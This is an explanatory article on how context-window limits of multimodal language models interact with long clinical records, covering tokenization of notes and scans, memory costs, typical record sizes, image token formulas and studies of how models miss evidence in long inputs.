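# Context-length limits of multimodal language models and long clinical records

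## What a context window is and why it is limited

A multimodal language model takes images, and sometimes audio or video, as well as text. Hospitals and researchers now give these models material from electronic health records (EHRs), the digital files that hold a patient's notes, reports, laboratory values, medications and codes, with links to the scans. A doctor might ask for a summary of ten years of care, or whether the nodule on today's CT was already there in 2019. The model can answer only from what it learned in training and what the request contains. The context window is the maximum size of that request.

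The record of a long illness can exceed the context window. Even when a record fits, models often overlook information in the middle of a long input or confuse it with similar information nearby. Developers of clinical systems therefore have to choose what to include, what to shorten and how to arrange it. Most clinical research on these choices has used only text, and the results may not hold for text with images.

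### Tokens from text and from images

The window's size is measured in tokens, the units in which a model reads and writes. A program called a tokenizer cuts text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common word is usually one token, while a long or rare word, such as a drug name, breaks into several. Google's *Understand and count tokens* gives a rule of thumb for Gemini models of about four characters per token, or 60 to 80 English words per 100 tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and does all further computation on vectors.

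Multimodal models convert images into vectors, as they do text, but by a different process. In Gemma 3, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run) that Google released in 2025, the software resizes the picture to 896 by 896 pixels and cuts it into patches of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 64 rows of 64, or 4,096 patches. A vision encoder, a separate network trained on images, computes a vector for each patch. Gemma 3 averages these vectors in blocks of sixteen, leaving 256, and a small further layer converts them to the same length as the text vectors. The resulting 256 image tokens go into the sequence between the text before the picture and the text after it.

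From that point on, an image token takes up as much of the context window as a text token, and the model no longer has the original pixels. Unless the software first crops it into several images, a mammogram several thousand pixels wide loses most of its fine detail in the resizing, and no later step can recover it. Some newer models let the user choose between more detail and fewer tokens. Google's *Get started with Gemini 3* lists ceilings of 280, 560 or 1,120 tokens per image, depending on the resolution setting.

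### What shares the window

The record shares the context window with other material. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, the count for the company's Claude models includes the standing instructions, every message so far, images and documents, the definitions of any tools the model may use, and the results those tools return. It also includes the model's answer and the reasoning it writes out before answering.

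A conversation about one patient fills the context window faster than the length of the questions would suggest. The model keeps nothing between requests, so the software resends the whole conversation, including the record, at every turn. Suppose the record takes up 700,000 tokens of a 1,000,000-token window. The remaining 300,000 must hold all the questions and answers and, on recent Claude models, the reasoning from earlier turns, which Anthropic's software keeps by default. Prompt caching stores the processed form of a repeated prompt to make later requests cheaper, but it doesn't free any space in the window, because Anthropic counts cached tokens the same as others.

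The output limit is a separate, smaller cap on the length of one reply, though people often confuse it with the context window. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists a context window of 1,050,000 tokens, which is the sum of a 922,000-token input limit and a 128,000-token output limit. The window therefore overstates how long a record the model can take. A 950,000-token record doesn't fit, even if the doctor only wants a yes-or-no answer.

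Providers may also cap the number of images. Anthropic accepts up to 600 images or PDF pages per request on its models with a 1,000,000-token window, and up to 100 on those with a 200,000-token window. It warns that large files can exceed the limit on request size before they reach the token limit. One CT study can have more than 600 slices, so the token limit may not be the one that matters for scans.

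The context window starts empty with each new conversation. Some products appear to remember users between conversations because they save text elsewhere and put some of it back into the window, where it takes up space like any other text. What the model learned in training is stored in its weights and uses no tokens, but it doesn't include new facts about a particular patient, such as this morning's potassium level.

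### Why there is a limit at all

Nearly all current language models rely on an operation called attention. Each layer computes a query, a key and a value vector for every token. To update a token, the layer takes the dot product of that token's query with the key of each token up to and including itself, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the tokens' values using those weights. This is how a creatinine result on page 40 of a record can affect how the model processes a drug dose on page 900.

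Attention also requires a lot of computation. With *n* tokens there are about *n*²/2 pairs to compare, so doubling the length of the input quadruples this work. The rest of the computation grows only in proportion to the length, so the quadratic growth matters little for short prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, a text-only open-weight model that Meta released in 2024, attention begins to take more computation than everything else combined at about 60,000 tokens, by a rough estimate. Better software has made the comparisons much faster and removed the need to hold all of them in memory at once, but with full attention the number of comparisons stays the same.

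Memory is often the tighter constraint for whoever runs the model. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change while the model writes its answer, so the software stores them instead of computing them again for each new word. The space this takes is

2 × layers × key-value heads × head size × bytes per number × tokens

where the 2 stands for one key and one value, and a head is one of several attention calculations that run side by side in a layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head size of 128, and normally stores each number in 2 bytes. That gives 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes for every token.

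| Tokens in the window | Pairs to compare, per head | Key-value memory |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 32 million | 1.05 GB |
| 128,000 | 8.2 billion | 16.8 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 500 billion | 131 GB |

The model's own weights take about 16 GB, so at 128,000 tokens one user's prompt needs as much memory as the model itself. Ten clinicians with ten long records would need about 168 GB on top of the weights. (The last row is arithmetic only, since Meta built this model for inputs of up to 128,000 tokens.)

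Designers have found ways to reduce the memory that keys and values need. Llama 3.1 8B already uses one. Its 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, and without that sharing every figure in the memory column would be four times as large. In Gemma 3, five out of every six layers attend to only the last 1,024 tokens, so those layers can discard older keys and values. Storing each number in one byte instead of two cuts the total in half but may reduce accuracy. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the layer counts of their flagship models, so outsiders can't calculate how much memory those models need.

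A model also has to learn to handle long inputs, so more hardware alone would not remove the limit. Attention has no built-in way to represent the order of tokens, so designers encode each token's position. Older models looked the position up in a table with a fixed number of entries, and a table of 512 entries has none for token 513. Newer models compute the position with a formula that works for any length, but a model trained only on distances of up to 8,000 tokens tends to produce poor output at 100,000. Developers therefore train first on short inputs, which takes less computation, and then on longer ones. Meta extended Llama 3.1 from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens in stages this way. The advertised window mostly reflects how far a developer took this training and how much memory it is willing to pay for. The usable context, the length up to which a model still answers a given kind of question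 reliably, is often shorter.

### Clinical models before the long window

Context windows were tiny until recently. ClinicalBERT, a text-only model from 2019 trained on hospital notes, had a position table of 512 entries, which limited its input to 512 tokens. By Google's rule of thumb, that is 300 to 400 words, shorter than many discharge summaries. Users had to split longer notes into pieces and combine the results, or drop the end of the note.

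Clinical-Longformer (2022) reached 4,096 tokens by using sparse attention. Most tokens attend only to their neighbours and a few selected tokens attend to the whole input, so computation grows in proportion to the input's length rather than its square. It beat ClinicalBERT on all ten of its developers' text-only tests. ClinicalMamba (2024), also text-only, dropped attention. It processes the notes in order and updates a summary of fixed size, so its memory use doesn't grow with the length of the record. However, that summary has to hold everything worth keeping from a long history, whereas a model with attention can still go back to the exact token.

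Models that match images to text had even shorter context windows. The best-known design, CLIP, which OpenAI published in 2021, trains an image encoder and a text encoder to give a picture and its caption similar vectors. A user can then search for an image by description, or classify a scan by checking which of several labels fits it best. CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, roughly 50 or 60 words. A radiology report can easily use that many words to describe the technique and the comparison studies before it states a finding.

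Sun, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *No Tokens Wasted*, measured how much text this cut-off discards. In a set of six million captioned images from biomedical papers, captions averaged 127 tokens. A 77-token limit discarded 55% of all caption text, about 434 million tokens, while a 512-token limit discarded 2.2%. They then trained the same model, BMC-LongCLIP, with limits of 77, 154 and 512 tokens and otherwise identical settings.

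The tests used images with text, and one of them took 1,000 articles from 2025 and joined each figure's caption to the passages that discuss the figure. Given this long description, the 77-token version ranked the right image first 37.2% of the time, the 154-token version 44.2% and the 512-token version 68.9%. The gain is large, but the test favours the longer versions, because a model that receives only the opening of a long description is at a disadvantage.

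The gain from a longer context nearly disappeared on hospital material. Sun and colleagues also paired 1,000 chest X-rays with their full radiology reports. Given a report, the 77-token version of the model ranked the right X-ray in its top ten 9.4% of the time, the 154-token version 10.7%, and the 512-token version, which had room for the whole report, 10.3%. Guessing would give 1%. The gain may have been small because the model had trained on journal figures rather than hospital reports, or because chest X-ray reports are so similar that many of them would fit many images.

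Results were similar for image classification, where the labels are short anyway. Average accuracy over 39 datasets rose from 48.2% at 77 tokens to 50.2% at 154, and was still 50.2% at 512. Between the shortest and longest limits, accuracy rose from 59.4% to 63.2% in radiology but fell from 40.8% to 35.0% in biology. BiomedCLIP, an older model with a 256-token limit, is another reason for caution about crediting length alone. It ranked the right image first 68.8% of the time on the journal test, about the same as the 512-token model. Its training data was different, so the comparison isn't clean, but a 512-token window clearly wasn't needed to reach that score.

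### What happens when the input is too long

Software for CLIP-style models commonly cuts off text beyond the context limit and processes the rest. Sun and colleagues describe this as usual practice in both training and use. The result looks normal, so the user may never learn that the report was truncated. Some programs that run language models locally also truncate the prompt when it is longer than the window an administrator has set.

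Commercial services tend to be stricter about input. If the prompt alone is larger than the window, Anthropic returns an error without running the model. Users of the Claude chat application get a similar refusal, with advice to attach fewer or smaller files or to start a new conversation. These errors are annoying but safe, because users can't mistake them for answers.

If a prompt fits in the context window but leaves too little space for the reply, older Claude models reject the request in advance. Since the 4.5 generation, Anthropic's service accepts the request, and if the reply reaches the limit of the window, it stops there and includes a code that gives the reason. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* tells developers to treat that response as truncated. A hospital's software has to check for the code, because otherwise a list of fourteen drugs that breaks off after the ninth looks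 like a complete list of nine.

In long chats, the oldest material is usually removed first. Some chat applications drop the earliest turns as new ones arrive, and others replace them with a summary. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* describes summarization for paying users who have code execution switched on, and developers can also have the service summarize earlier turns for them. Both methods suit ordinary conversation, where the latest messages matter most, but they suit clinical use much less well because users tend to paste the record in at the start. An hour later the model may be working from a summary of the record, and its next answer can't take into account an allergy that the summary left out.

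### Window sizes in December 2026

The leading commercial models now have context windows of about a million tokens. OpenAI's *Compare models* lists 1,050,000 tokens for both the company's most capable current model, GPT-6.2 Astra, and its cheaper everyday model. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists 1,000,000 for all four of its latest models, from the large Claude Fable 5.2 to the small Claude Haiku 5.5. Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* (2026) reports a one-million-token window. AI Toolbox (2026), a company that sells a browser extension for chat models, gives the exact figure for every Gemini 4 model as 1,048,576 tokens, shared by input and output.

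Open-weight models matter to hospitals that want to keep records on site, but their context windows are often shorter than those of closed models. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 31B* describes a family of models with windows of up to 256,000 tokens. Google's *Gemma 4 26B A4B IT* lists a window of 262,144 tokens for a version that runs faster because it uses only about 4 billion of its 26 billion parameters on each token. Qwen3-VL, an open-weight family that Alibaba released in late 2025, has a standard window of the same size. MedGemma, Google's 2025 medical adaptation of Gemma 3, has a window of 128,000 tokens and comes in a 4-billion-parameter version that runs on a single ordinary graphics card. All of these models accept images as well as text.

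| Model | Context window (tokens) | Longest answer (tokens) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 1,050,000 | 128,000 | OpenAI |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 1,000,000 | 128,000 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Neon, Carbon and Argon | 1,048,576 | 65,536 by default | AI Toolbox |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B (open weights) | 262,144 | 128,000 on Google's cloud | Google |

The commercial figures apply to the API, the interface through which a hospital's own software would send requests, and chat subscriptions can have smaller windows. Anthropic states that Claude Fable 5 takes 1,000,000 tokens through the API but 500,000 in a paid chat, so the lower figure reflects how the company runs its chat service, not a limit of the model. The gap is wider at Google, where the Gemini app takes 32,000 tokens without a paid plan, 128,000 on the cheapest plan and 1,000,000 on the two plans above it, according to AI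 Toolbox. A clinician who tests a long record in a free app may be using about 3% of the window that the same company sells to developers.

If a hospital runs a model on its own machines, the hardware may not support the full context length listed in the table. The key-value memory has to fit in the hardware's memory alongside the model's weights, and each simultaneous user needs a separate share of it. An administrator with one graphics card may well have to limit a 262,144-token model to a fraction of that length.

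## How many tokens a patient's record takes

The text of one patient's record can take from a few hundred to more than ten million tokens. Its length depends on how long the patient has been ill, how the hospital's staff write notes, and which parts of the record the software includes. Scans add more tokens. Model makers publish how they count tokens for images, so a developer can work out the size of a request before sending it.

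### What a record contains

Most of the prose in an EHR is in notes. Doctors write a long admission note, called a history and physical, when a patient enters hospital, then a progress note each day and a discharge summary at the end. Nurses, therapists and front-desk staff add their own notes, many of them about phone calls. Radiology reports and laboratory results usually sit in a separate part of the record.

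Most notes are short. Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022), in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*, analysed all 104 million notes that staff in the University of Pennsylvania's health system wrote about adult patients from 2015 to 2020. The median note had 62 words, and the median physician's note had 294. Discharge summaries are longer, averaging 1,437 tokens in the dataset of 35,851 summaries used in *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*.

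Most entries in a patient's record are structured data. *Temporal Evidence Allocation For Longitudinal Clinical Retrieval* (2026) describes 140 cancer patients with 1.24 million rows of structured data and 14,961 notes and reports, an average of about 8,800 rows and 107 documents per patient. *EHR-MPC* (2026) used coded hospital data from 36,930 patients, in which vital signs and laboratory values made up 90% of the entries and medications 5%.

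The number of tokens these rows take depends heavily on the format. *Evaluating Pretrained Language Semantics for Structured EHR Prediction Tasks* (2026) reports a median of 7.41 tokens per event when software writes each event as a short line of text with its time and value. Diagnoses tend to take more tokens because most readers need a description to understand the code. In *The Verbose Context Problem in Medical Records*, Kaul, Kim and colleagues (2026) put a typical code with its description at 8 to 20 tokens, as in "ICD-10 I21: Acute myocardial infarction".

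FHIR, the standard format in which hospitals exchange data, takes far more tokens because it wraps every value in field names, identifiers and links to other entries. In *FHIR-AgentBench*, Lee, Bach and colleagues (2025) tried giving models complete records in this format, without notes or images, and this consistently failed. The average patient had about 9,000 entries, which took about 3 million tokens, or about 330 per entry. At 7.41 tokens each, 9,000 events would take about 67,000 tokens. Both measurements come from MIMIC-IV, a public database of patients at a Boston hospital. They don't count exactly the same entries, but the 45-fold difference must come mostly from FHIR's field names, identifiers and links.

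### How long the notes are

In *Call me Dr Ishmael*, Patterson, Hekman and colleagues (2024) counted the notes already on file when patients arrived for 730,968 visits to two emergency departments in Wisconsin between 2006 and early 2023. In 2022 the median visit had 359 notes, containing 58,662 words or 98,308 tokens. A quarter of visits had more than 279,576 tokens. For patients then admitted to a general ward, the median was 165,193 tokens.

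That is about 1.7 tokens per word, slightly above the range in Google's rule of thumb, probably because notes are full of drug names, abbreviations and numbers.

Patterson and colleagues also found that, in the last thirteen months of their data, the notes were longer than *Moby Dick* at 19% of visits and longer than *War and Peace* at 3.7%. A chart with as many words as *War and Peace* would take about 950,000 tokens. The notes alone would therefore have exceeded GPT-6 Astra's input limit of 922,000 tokens at roughly one visit in 27.

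The true figures are higher, because the count leaves out laboratory, radiology and procedure reports, notes from other hospitals, and anything staff wrote during the visit itself. But counting by visit gives extra weight to frequent visitors, who have long charts. The median was 5 notes in 2006, and much of the growth since then came from records accumulating in a new computer system. That can't explain all of the growth, because the median number of tokens still rose by a fifth between 2018 and 2022.

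Records elsewhere can be much shorter. *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* (2026) covers 26,948 patients at 192 US practices, with an average of 14 notes per patient and 2,645 tokens per note. These notes are about ten times as long as those in Wisconsin, which include brief phone and nursing notes, so the number of notes is a poor guide to the number of tokens. *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* (2026) gives record lengths for 100 patients with a blood cancer in characters, which the table below converts at four characters per token. The records in *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) were shorter still, even though tokenizers built mainly from English text tend to split Finnish into more tokens.

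| Patients | Typical record (tokens) | Long record (tokens) | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency visits in Wisconsin, 2022 | median 98,308 | a quarter above 279,576 | Patterson and colleagues |
| The same, admitted to a general ward | median 165,193 | a quarter above 413,185 | Patterson and colleagues |
| 192 US practices | mean 37,110 | longest 417,776 | *Clinically Grounded Privacy Evaluation of Medical LMs* |
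| 100 myeloma patients | a third below about 32,000 | a tenth above about 135,000 | *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records* |
| Finnish records | median 8,197 | longest 26,739 | *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* |
| All adult patients in the Pennsylvania system, 2015–2020 | median about 7,300 | longest about 11 million | Steinkamp and colleagues |

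(The last row converts words to tokens at the Wisconsin ratio.)

### Why averages mislead

In Pennsylvania the median record had 4,285 words, the mean was 16,826, and the longest had 6.6 million. A small number of enormous files pulls the mean up to about four times the median. Structured data is skewed in the same way. *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (2026) measures hospital histories in codes from a special clinical vocabulary, which don't convert directly into a language model's tokens. The median history has 337 codes, the mean is 1,269, and the longest has 221,352. The 1.29 million New York patients in *Foundation Models for Clinical Records at Health System Scale* (2025) had a median of 21 visits and a maximum of 2,123.

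The typical Pennsylvania record is less than a tenth as long as the typical Wisconsin chart, and most of that difference probably comes from which patients the researchers counted. The Pennsylvania figure includes everyone with at least one note in six years, many of whom came only once for a minor problem such as a sore throat. The Wisconsin figure describes the chart at the time a doctor needed it. A hospital that plans to give a model whole records should use the Wisconsin kind of figure, because doctors ask the most questions about patients with long records.

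The sickest patients tend to have the longest records when their illness is long, but not when it is sudden. Across the whole Wisconsin study, patients aged 65 and over had a median of 138,972 tokens, compared with 13,071 for those aged 18 to 34. But patients who arrived by helicopter had a median of only four notes, presumably because most of them had never used that hospital before. Patients in the most urgent triage category also had shorter charts than those in the next most urgent category.

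Researchers who test models on long records deliberately choose patients with some of the longest ones. *A Living Benchmark for Information Retrieval from Electronic Health Records* (Cahoon, Stanwyck and colleagues, 2026) included only Stanford inpatients with at least 100 earlier notes. These patients had a median of 400 notes, a mean of about 940 and a maximum of 9,319. For one question in the benchmark, the oldest piece of evidence was 7.2 million tokens before the end of the record, far beyond the context window of any model on the market.

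### Copied text

Much of this text is repetition. Steinkamp and colleagues checked every run of ten words in a note and marked all ten as duplicates if the run had appeared earlier in that note or in the patient's previous notes. By this test, 50.1% of the 33 billion words in their collection were duplicates. Of the duplicate text, 54% matched earlier text by the same clinician and 46% matched text by a colleague. The test counts a paraphrase as new text, so the real amount of repeated information is probably higher, although some matches come from shared templates rather than copying.

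The share of duplicate text rose from 33% in notes from 2015 to 54% in notes from 2020. It also rises with the size of the record, levelling off near 60%, so the records that are hardest to fit into a context window are also the most repetitive. In a record of 280,000 tokens, between 140,000 and 170,000 would probably repeat earlier wording.

Steinkamp and colleagues attribute this to the software rather than to careless doctors. The software requires a new document for each encounter and each author, so a doctor who wants an important fact to stay visible has to copy it into the latest note. Notes with little copying spread information across many documents. A phone note adds 42 new words on average, so a reader has to open about a dozen of them to collect 500, while an inpatient history and physical adds 798. If a hospital banned copying and changed nothing else, the same facts would end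 up scattered over hundreds of small notes.

Copying also spreads mistakes, and a model given the whole record receives every copy. Once several authors have copied a wrong diagnosis, it is hard to correct every copy, and the software has no way to mark the text as wrong.

### How models count images

OpenAI covers an image with patches of 32 by 32 pixels and multiplies their number by a factor that depends on the model. For GPT-6 Astra the factor is 1.2:

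tokens = ⌈width / 32⌉ × ⌈height / 32⌉ × 1.2

The brackets mean rounding up, so a strip one pixel wide at the edge of the picture costs a whole extra row of patches. Anthropic's *Vision* gives a formula with smaller patches and no multiplier:

tokens = ⌈width / 28⌉ × ⌈height / 28⌉

An image of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels takes 1,229 tokens by the first formula and 1,369 by the second. Both companies shrink images that exceed their size limits before applying the formula, and those limits differ a good deal.

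| | GPT-6 Astra | Claude models since version 4.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Most tokens per image | 3,000 at "high" detail, 36,000 at "original" detail | 4,784 |
| Longest side | shrinks images above 65,535 pixels | rejects images above 8,000 pixels, shrinks those above 2,576 |
| Images per request | 1,500 | 600 |
| Size of request | 512 MB | 128 MB |

OpenAI's "high" setting allows 2,500 patches, equivalent to an image of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels. If a developer doesn't choose a setting, the service keeps the image at its original size, up to 30,000 patches. A chest radiograph of 2,500 by 3,000 pixels then takes 8,912 tokens, about three times as many as at "high". OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* uses the example of a 6,000 by 6,000 pixel image, which needs 35,344 patches. At original size, the service rejects this image because it exceeds the 30,000-patch limit, but at "high" it shrinks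 the image to 2,500 patches and accepts it.

When a request to Claude contains more than 20 images, including those from earlier turns, Anthropic applies a stricter limit to every image and advises keeping each side to 3,000 pixels or less.

Shrinking merges neighbouring pixels, so thin lines and small dots fade first. The radiograph above has to shrink by a factor of about 1.7 on each side to fit within 2,500 patches, which narrows a three-pixel-wide hairline fracture to less than two pixels. Scanned letters from other hospitals also lose detail. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* describes an A4 page of 1,075 by 1,520 pixels that older Claude models reduce to 924 by 1,307, which may be enough to blur small print. The service shrinks images without telling the user, but a developer can set an option that returns an error instead.

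### One patient worked through

Consider an invented patient with a long history of lung disease. The record holds 400 notes of 700 tokens each, one chest CT and four chest radiographs. By OpenAI's formula, with the images at "high" detail, the request looks like this:

| Item | Calculation | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 400 × 700 | 280,000 |
| CT, 300 slices of 512 × 512 pixels | 16 × 16 × 1.2, rounded up to 308, × 300 | 92,400 |
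| Radiographs | 4 × 3,000 | 12,000 |
| Total | | 384,400 |

This record is large but not rare, since a quarter of the emergency visits in Wisconsin had about as much text or more. It fills less than half of the million-token windows of the leading commercial models. The notes alone are too long for the 262,144-token windows of Gemma 4 and Qwen3-VL. MedGemma's 128,000-token window could hold 182 of the 400 notes and no images.

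Anthropic's smaller patches increase the number of tokens the CT takes. Each slice takes 19 × 19 = 361 tokens, so the scan takes 108,300. With the radiographs at Claude's maximum of 4,784 tokens each, the total is about 407,000, if the notes take the same number of tokens. That is within the 500,000 tokens of a paid Claude chat, but the chat accepts only 20 images per message, so a doctor would have to spread the 304 images over 16 messages.

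The calculation assumes one picture per slice, which is optimistic. A CT scanner distinguishes thousands of levels of density, but an ordinary JPEG holds only 256 shades of grey, so each picture is made to show a particular range of densities. The range that makes lung tissue visible hides most of the detail in bone. Sending every slice in three ranges would raise the CT's total to 277,200 tokens.

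A seriously ill patient is also likely to have more than one CT. A cancer patient scanned every three months has eight CTs in two years. At 300 slices each, that makes 2,400 images and 739,200 tokens. Together with the notes, these exceed GPT-6 Astra's input limit, and the images alone exceed its limit of 1,500 per request. Two CTs and four radiographs, 604 images in total, are enough to exceed Claude's limit of 600.

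A model may be unable to interpret a scan that fits in its context window. OpenAI warns in its documentation that the model is "not suitable for interpreting specialized medical images like CT scans". Anthropic states that it did not design Claude to interpret CT or MRI scans. In the invented patient's request, a quarter of the tokens would go to images that the makers advise against having their models interpret.

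### Pathology slides

A digital pathology slide is too large for any of these models. A slide scanned at high magnification may measure 100,000 by 80,000 pixels. At full size, GPT-6 Astra would need 3,125 × 2,500 patches, or about 7.8 million, which is 260 times the number OpenAI allows in one image. Those patches would take 9.4 million tokens, ten times the model's input limit.

The slide has to shrink about 56-fold on each side to fit into 2,500 patches, because √(7,812,500 / 2,500) ≈ 56. That leaves roughly 1,800 by 1,400 pixels. Scanners commonly record 0.25 micrometres of tissue per pixel, so each remaining pixel would cover 14 micrometres, more than the width of most cell nuclei. The model might still make out the outline of the tissue or a large tumour, but it could not count dividing cells, which pathologists do to grade some cancers. Even at the maximum of 30,000 patches, the slide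 would have to shrink 16-fold on each side.

Cropping keeps the detail but loses the overview. A crop of 1,600 by 1,600 pixels takes 3,000 tokens and isn't shrunk, but it covers only 0.4 millimetres of the slide's 25-millimetre width. Covering the whole slide would take 3,150 crops, and GPT-6 Astra's input limit allows only 307. Software can skip the empty glass, but a pathologist or another program still has to choose which regions to send, and the model can't find a tumour outside them.

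### Sending less than the whole scan

Developers often reduce a CT by sending only some of its slices. In *ClinFusion*, Yuan, Qian and colleagues (2026) used 32 slices of 256 by 256 pixels for most of the models they compared. Such a sample takes 2,464 tokens by OpenAI's formula, less than 3% of what the full scan takes. But if the original slices are one millimetre thick, the 32 that remain are more than nine millimetres apart, and a five-millimetre nodule can fall between two of them. Sampling works better when someone already knows where to look, for instance because the report names the slice.

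A model can also have an encoder that processes the scan as a volume. Razzaq, Taj and Iqbal (2026), in *Multimodal AI in Healthcare*, list the computation that 3D scans require among the field's persistent problems, and a dedicated encoder is one way to keep that load out of the language model. ClinFusion, which Alibaba researchers built on Qwen3-VL, works in several steps:

1. A 3D encoder takes 32 slices together and compresses them into four layers of features.
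2. Ordinary image encoders process four of the slices separately.
3. Each position in those four slices then draws in information from the same area in all four 3D layers.
4. Only the four enriched slices go on to the language model, so the scan takes up no more of the window than four pictures would.

When Yuan and colleagues switched off the 3D encoder, average accuracy on questions about scans fell from 65.8 to 62.8. The score for written reports, which penalizes missed and invented findings, fell from 15.7 to 11.7 out of 100. These results, from images with text, suggest that the encoder helps. They don't show that it works better than sending every slice, because the model without the encoder received only four slices and had been trained with the encoder on. Report scores are low even with the encoder. The larger version of ClinFusion had the best score in the comparison on one set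 of chest CTs, at 23.9. On a set of abdominal CTs it scored 16.1, below the 23.4 of Gemini 3 Flash, a general model.

A 3D encoder has to be part of the model, so a hospital can't add one to GPT-6 Astra or Claude through the API. It also compresses the scan before the model reads the question, so any small finding it discards is no longer available when a doctor asks about it.

The radiologist's report is the shortest substitute for a scan. A 300-word report takes about 500 tokens, against 92,400 for the CT, and it contains a specialist's judgement. But the model then has only what the radiologist wrote down, and Yuan and colleagues point out that a report sometimes covers only the areas relevant to the reason for the scan. Suppose a doctor asks whether today's nodule was already there in 2019, and the 2019 report doesn't mention one. There may have been no nodule, or the radiologist may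 have been looking for a blood clot and left a tiny spot out of the report. Only the images can show which, and sending both CTs in full would take 184,800 tokens.

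## Why a model can miss what is inside its window

The invented lung patient's notes and scans fit easily in a million-token window, but that only means the service will accept the request. How well the model answers depends on its usable context, the length it can handle reliably. The developer sets a single context window for each model, while usable context has to be measured and varies with the question and how many errors are acceptable. A model might quote one potassium result correctly from 800,000 tokens of notes and still confuse the order of three chemotherapy courses at 50,000.

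"The record fits, so the model can use it" sounds like a single step, but it needs five premises:

1. The whole record is in the prompt.
2. The model can find a fact wherever it lies.
3. The model can tell that fact from similar ones.
4. The model can join facts from different notes.
5. Once the model has the facts, the rest of the text doesn't harm its reasoning.

A large enough window makes it possible to send the whole record, but it doesn't address the other reasons a model can miss information. A wrong answer doesn't reveal what went wrong, so researchers have to change one factor at a time and hold the rest constant.

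### Where the evidence lies

The best-known experiment on position used only text. In *Lost in the Middle*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2023) gave models questions that people had typed into Google, each with 10, 20 or 30 short Wikipedia passages. Exactly one passage contained the answer, and the others were the closest matches a search program could find that did not contain it. Liu and colleagues moved the answer passage to different places in the list.

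Given 20 passages (about 3,000 tokens), GPT-3.5-Turbo answered 75.8% of the questions correctly when the answer was in the first passage, 53.8% when it was in the tenth and 63.2% when it was in the last. With no passages, it got 56.1% right from what it had learned in training, slightly more than when the answer was in the tenth passage. A version of the model with a window four times as large had almost the same score as the original at each position. Claude 1.3's score varied by only about four points across positions.

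Attention can reach any earlier token, so the basic design doesn't force a model to neglect the middle of its context. *Make Your LLM Fully Utilize the Context*, a text-only study from 2024, attributes this neglect to training that rarely teaches a model that any position may matter. In the study, training a 7-billion-parameter model on questions whose answers lay in segments of about 128 tokens, placed anywhere in 4,000 to 32,000 tokens of text, removed most of the drop in performance on information in the middle.

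The U-shaped curve of 2023 is a poor guide to any particular model today, because later tests found different patterns. In the text-only experiments of *HELMET* (2024), at up to 128,000 tokens, models generally did best with text near the end of the input, and on long inputs they often did better with a fact in the middle than at the start. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025), a report on 18 models, includes a simple needle test, which hides one sentence in a long text and asks the model for it. Performance did not differ notably across the 11 positions tested.

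### Similar passages

Chroma also tested distractors, passages that resemble the evidence but don't answer the question. One question asked for the best writing advice the narrator had received from a college classmate. The distractors included advice from a college professor and advice from the classmate that the narrator no longer believed. The correct sentence closely matched the question's wording, so it was easy to find on its own. One distractor lowered accuracy, four lowered it further, and the harm grew as the input got longer.

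Patient records are full of details that resemble the right answer to a question but are not it, such as the mother's breast cancer, last year's creatinine, or a drug that one doctor proposed and another stopped. In Chroma's tests, Claude models often declined to answer when they were uncertain, while GPT models most often gave a confident wrong answer. Accuracy also fell faster as prompts grew longer when the question was less similar in meaning to the sentence that answered it. A question about blood thinners is harder in this way when the note mentions only apixaban. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it has an interest in showing that long prompts work badly, but it published the code for its experiments.

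The best models have improved a great deal since then. MRCR, a text-only test, puts several similar requests into a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the reply to one of them, such as the fifth. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) compares March scores on the version with eight similar requests. The scores of three models that all advertised million-token windows differed by a factor of three. OpenAI's newer scores are from September.

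| Model | Length of input (tokens) | Score | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 million | 24.5% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.4 | 512,000 to 1 million | 36.6% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 million | 76% | *Long Context Benchmarks* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 512,000 to 1 million | 73.8% | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra | 512,000 to 1 million | 96.3% | OpenAI |

GPT-6 Astra scored 100% between 256,000 and 512,000 tokens. OpenAI gives no figure for 128,000 tokens, but a perfect score at two to four times that length suggests the model would handle it well. The software blogger Willison said OpenAI may have overcome one of the lasting problems of long context. The model now seems able to find and copy the right passage across nearly its whole window.

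That result may not hold for hospitals. OpenAI's comparison includes no results for Claude or Gemini, and the open-weight models that hospitals can run on site are often much smaller. The test prompt also specifies exactly which item to fetch, whereas a doctor who asks why a drug was stopped may not know which note gives the reason, or whether any note does.

### Evidence in several notes

Many clinical questions need more than one fact. To say whether a tumour grew during treatment, for example, a model needs two measurements and the dates of the treatment. The more facts a question needs, the more likely the model is to miss at least one. If it finds each fact 95% of the time, and its misses are independent, it finds all six facts in a six-fact question only 74% of the time.

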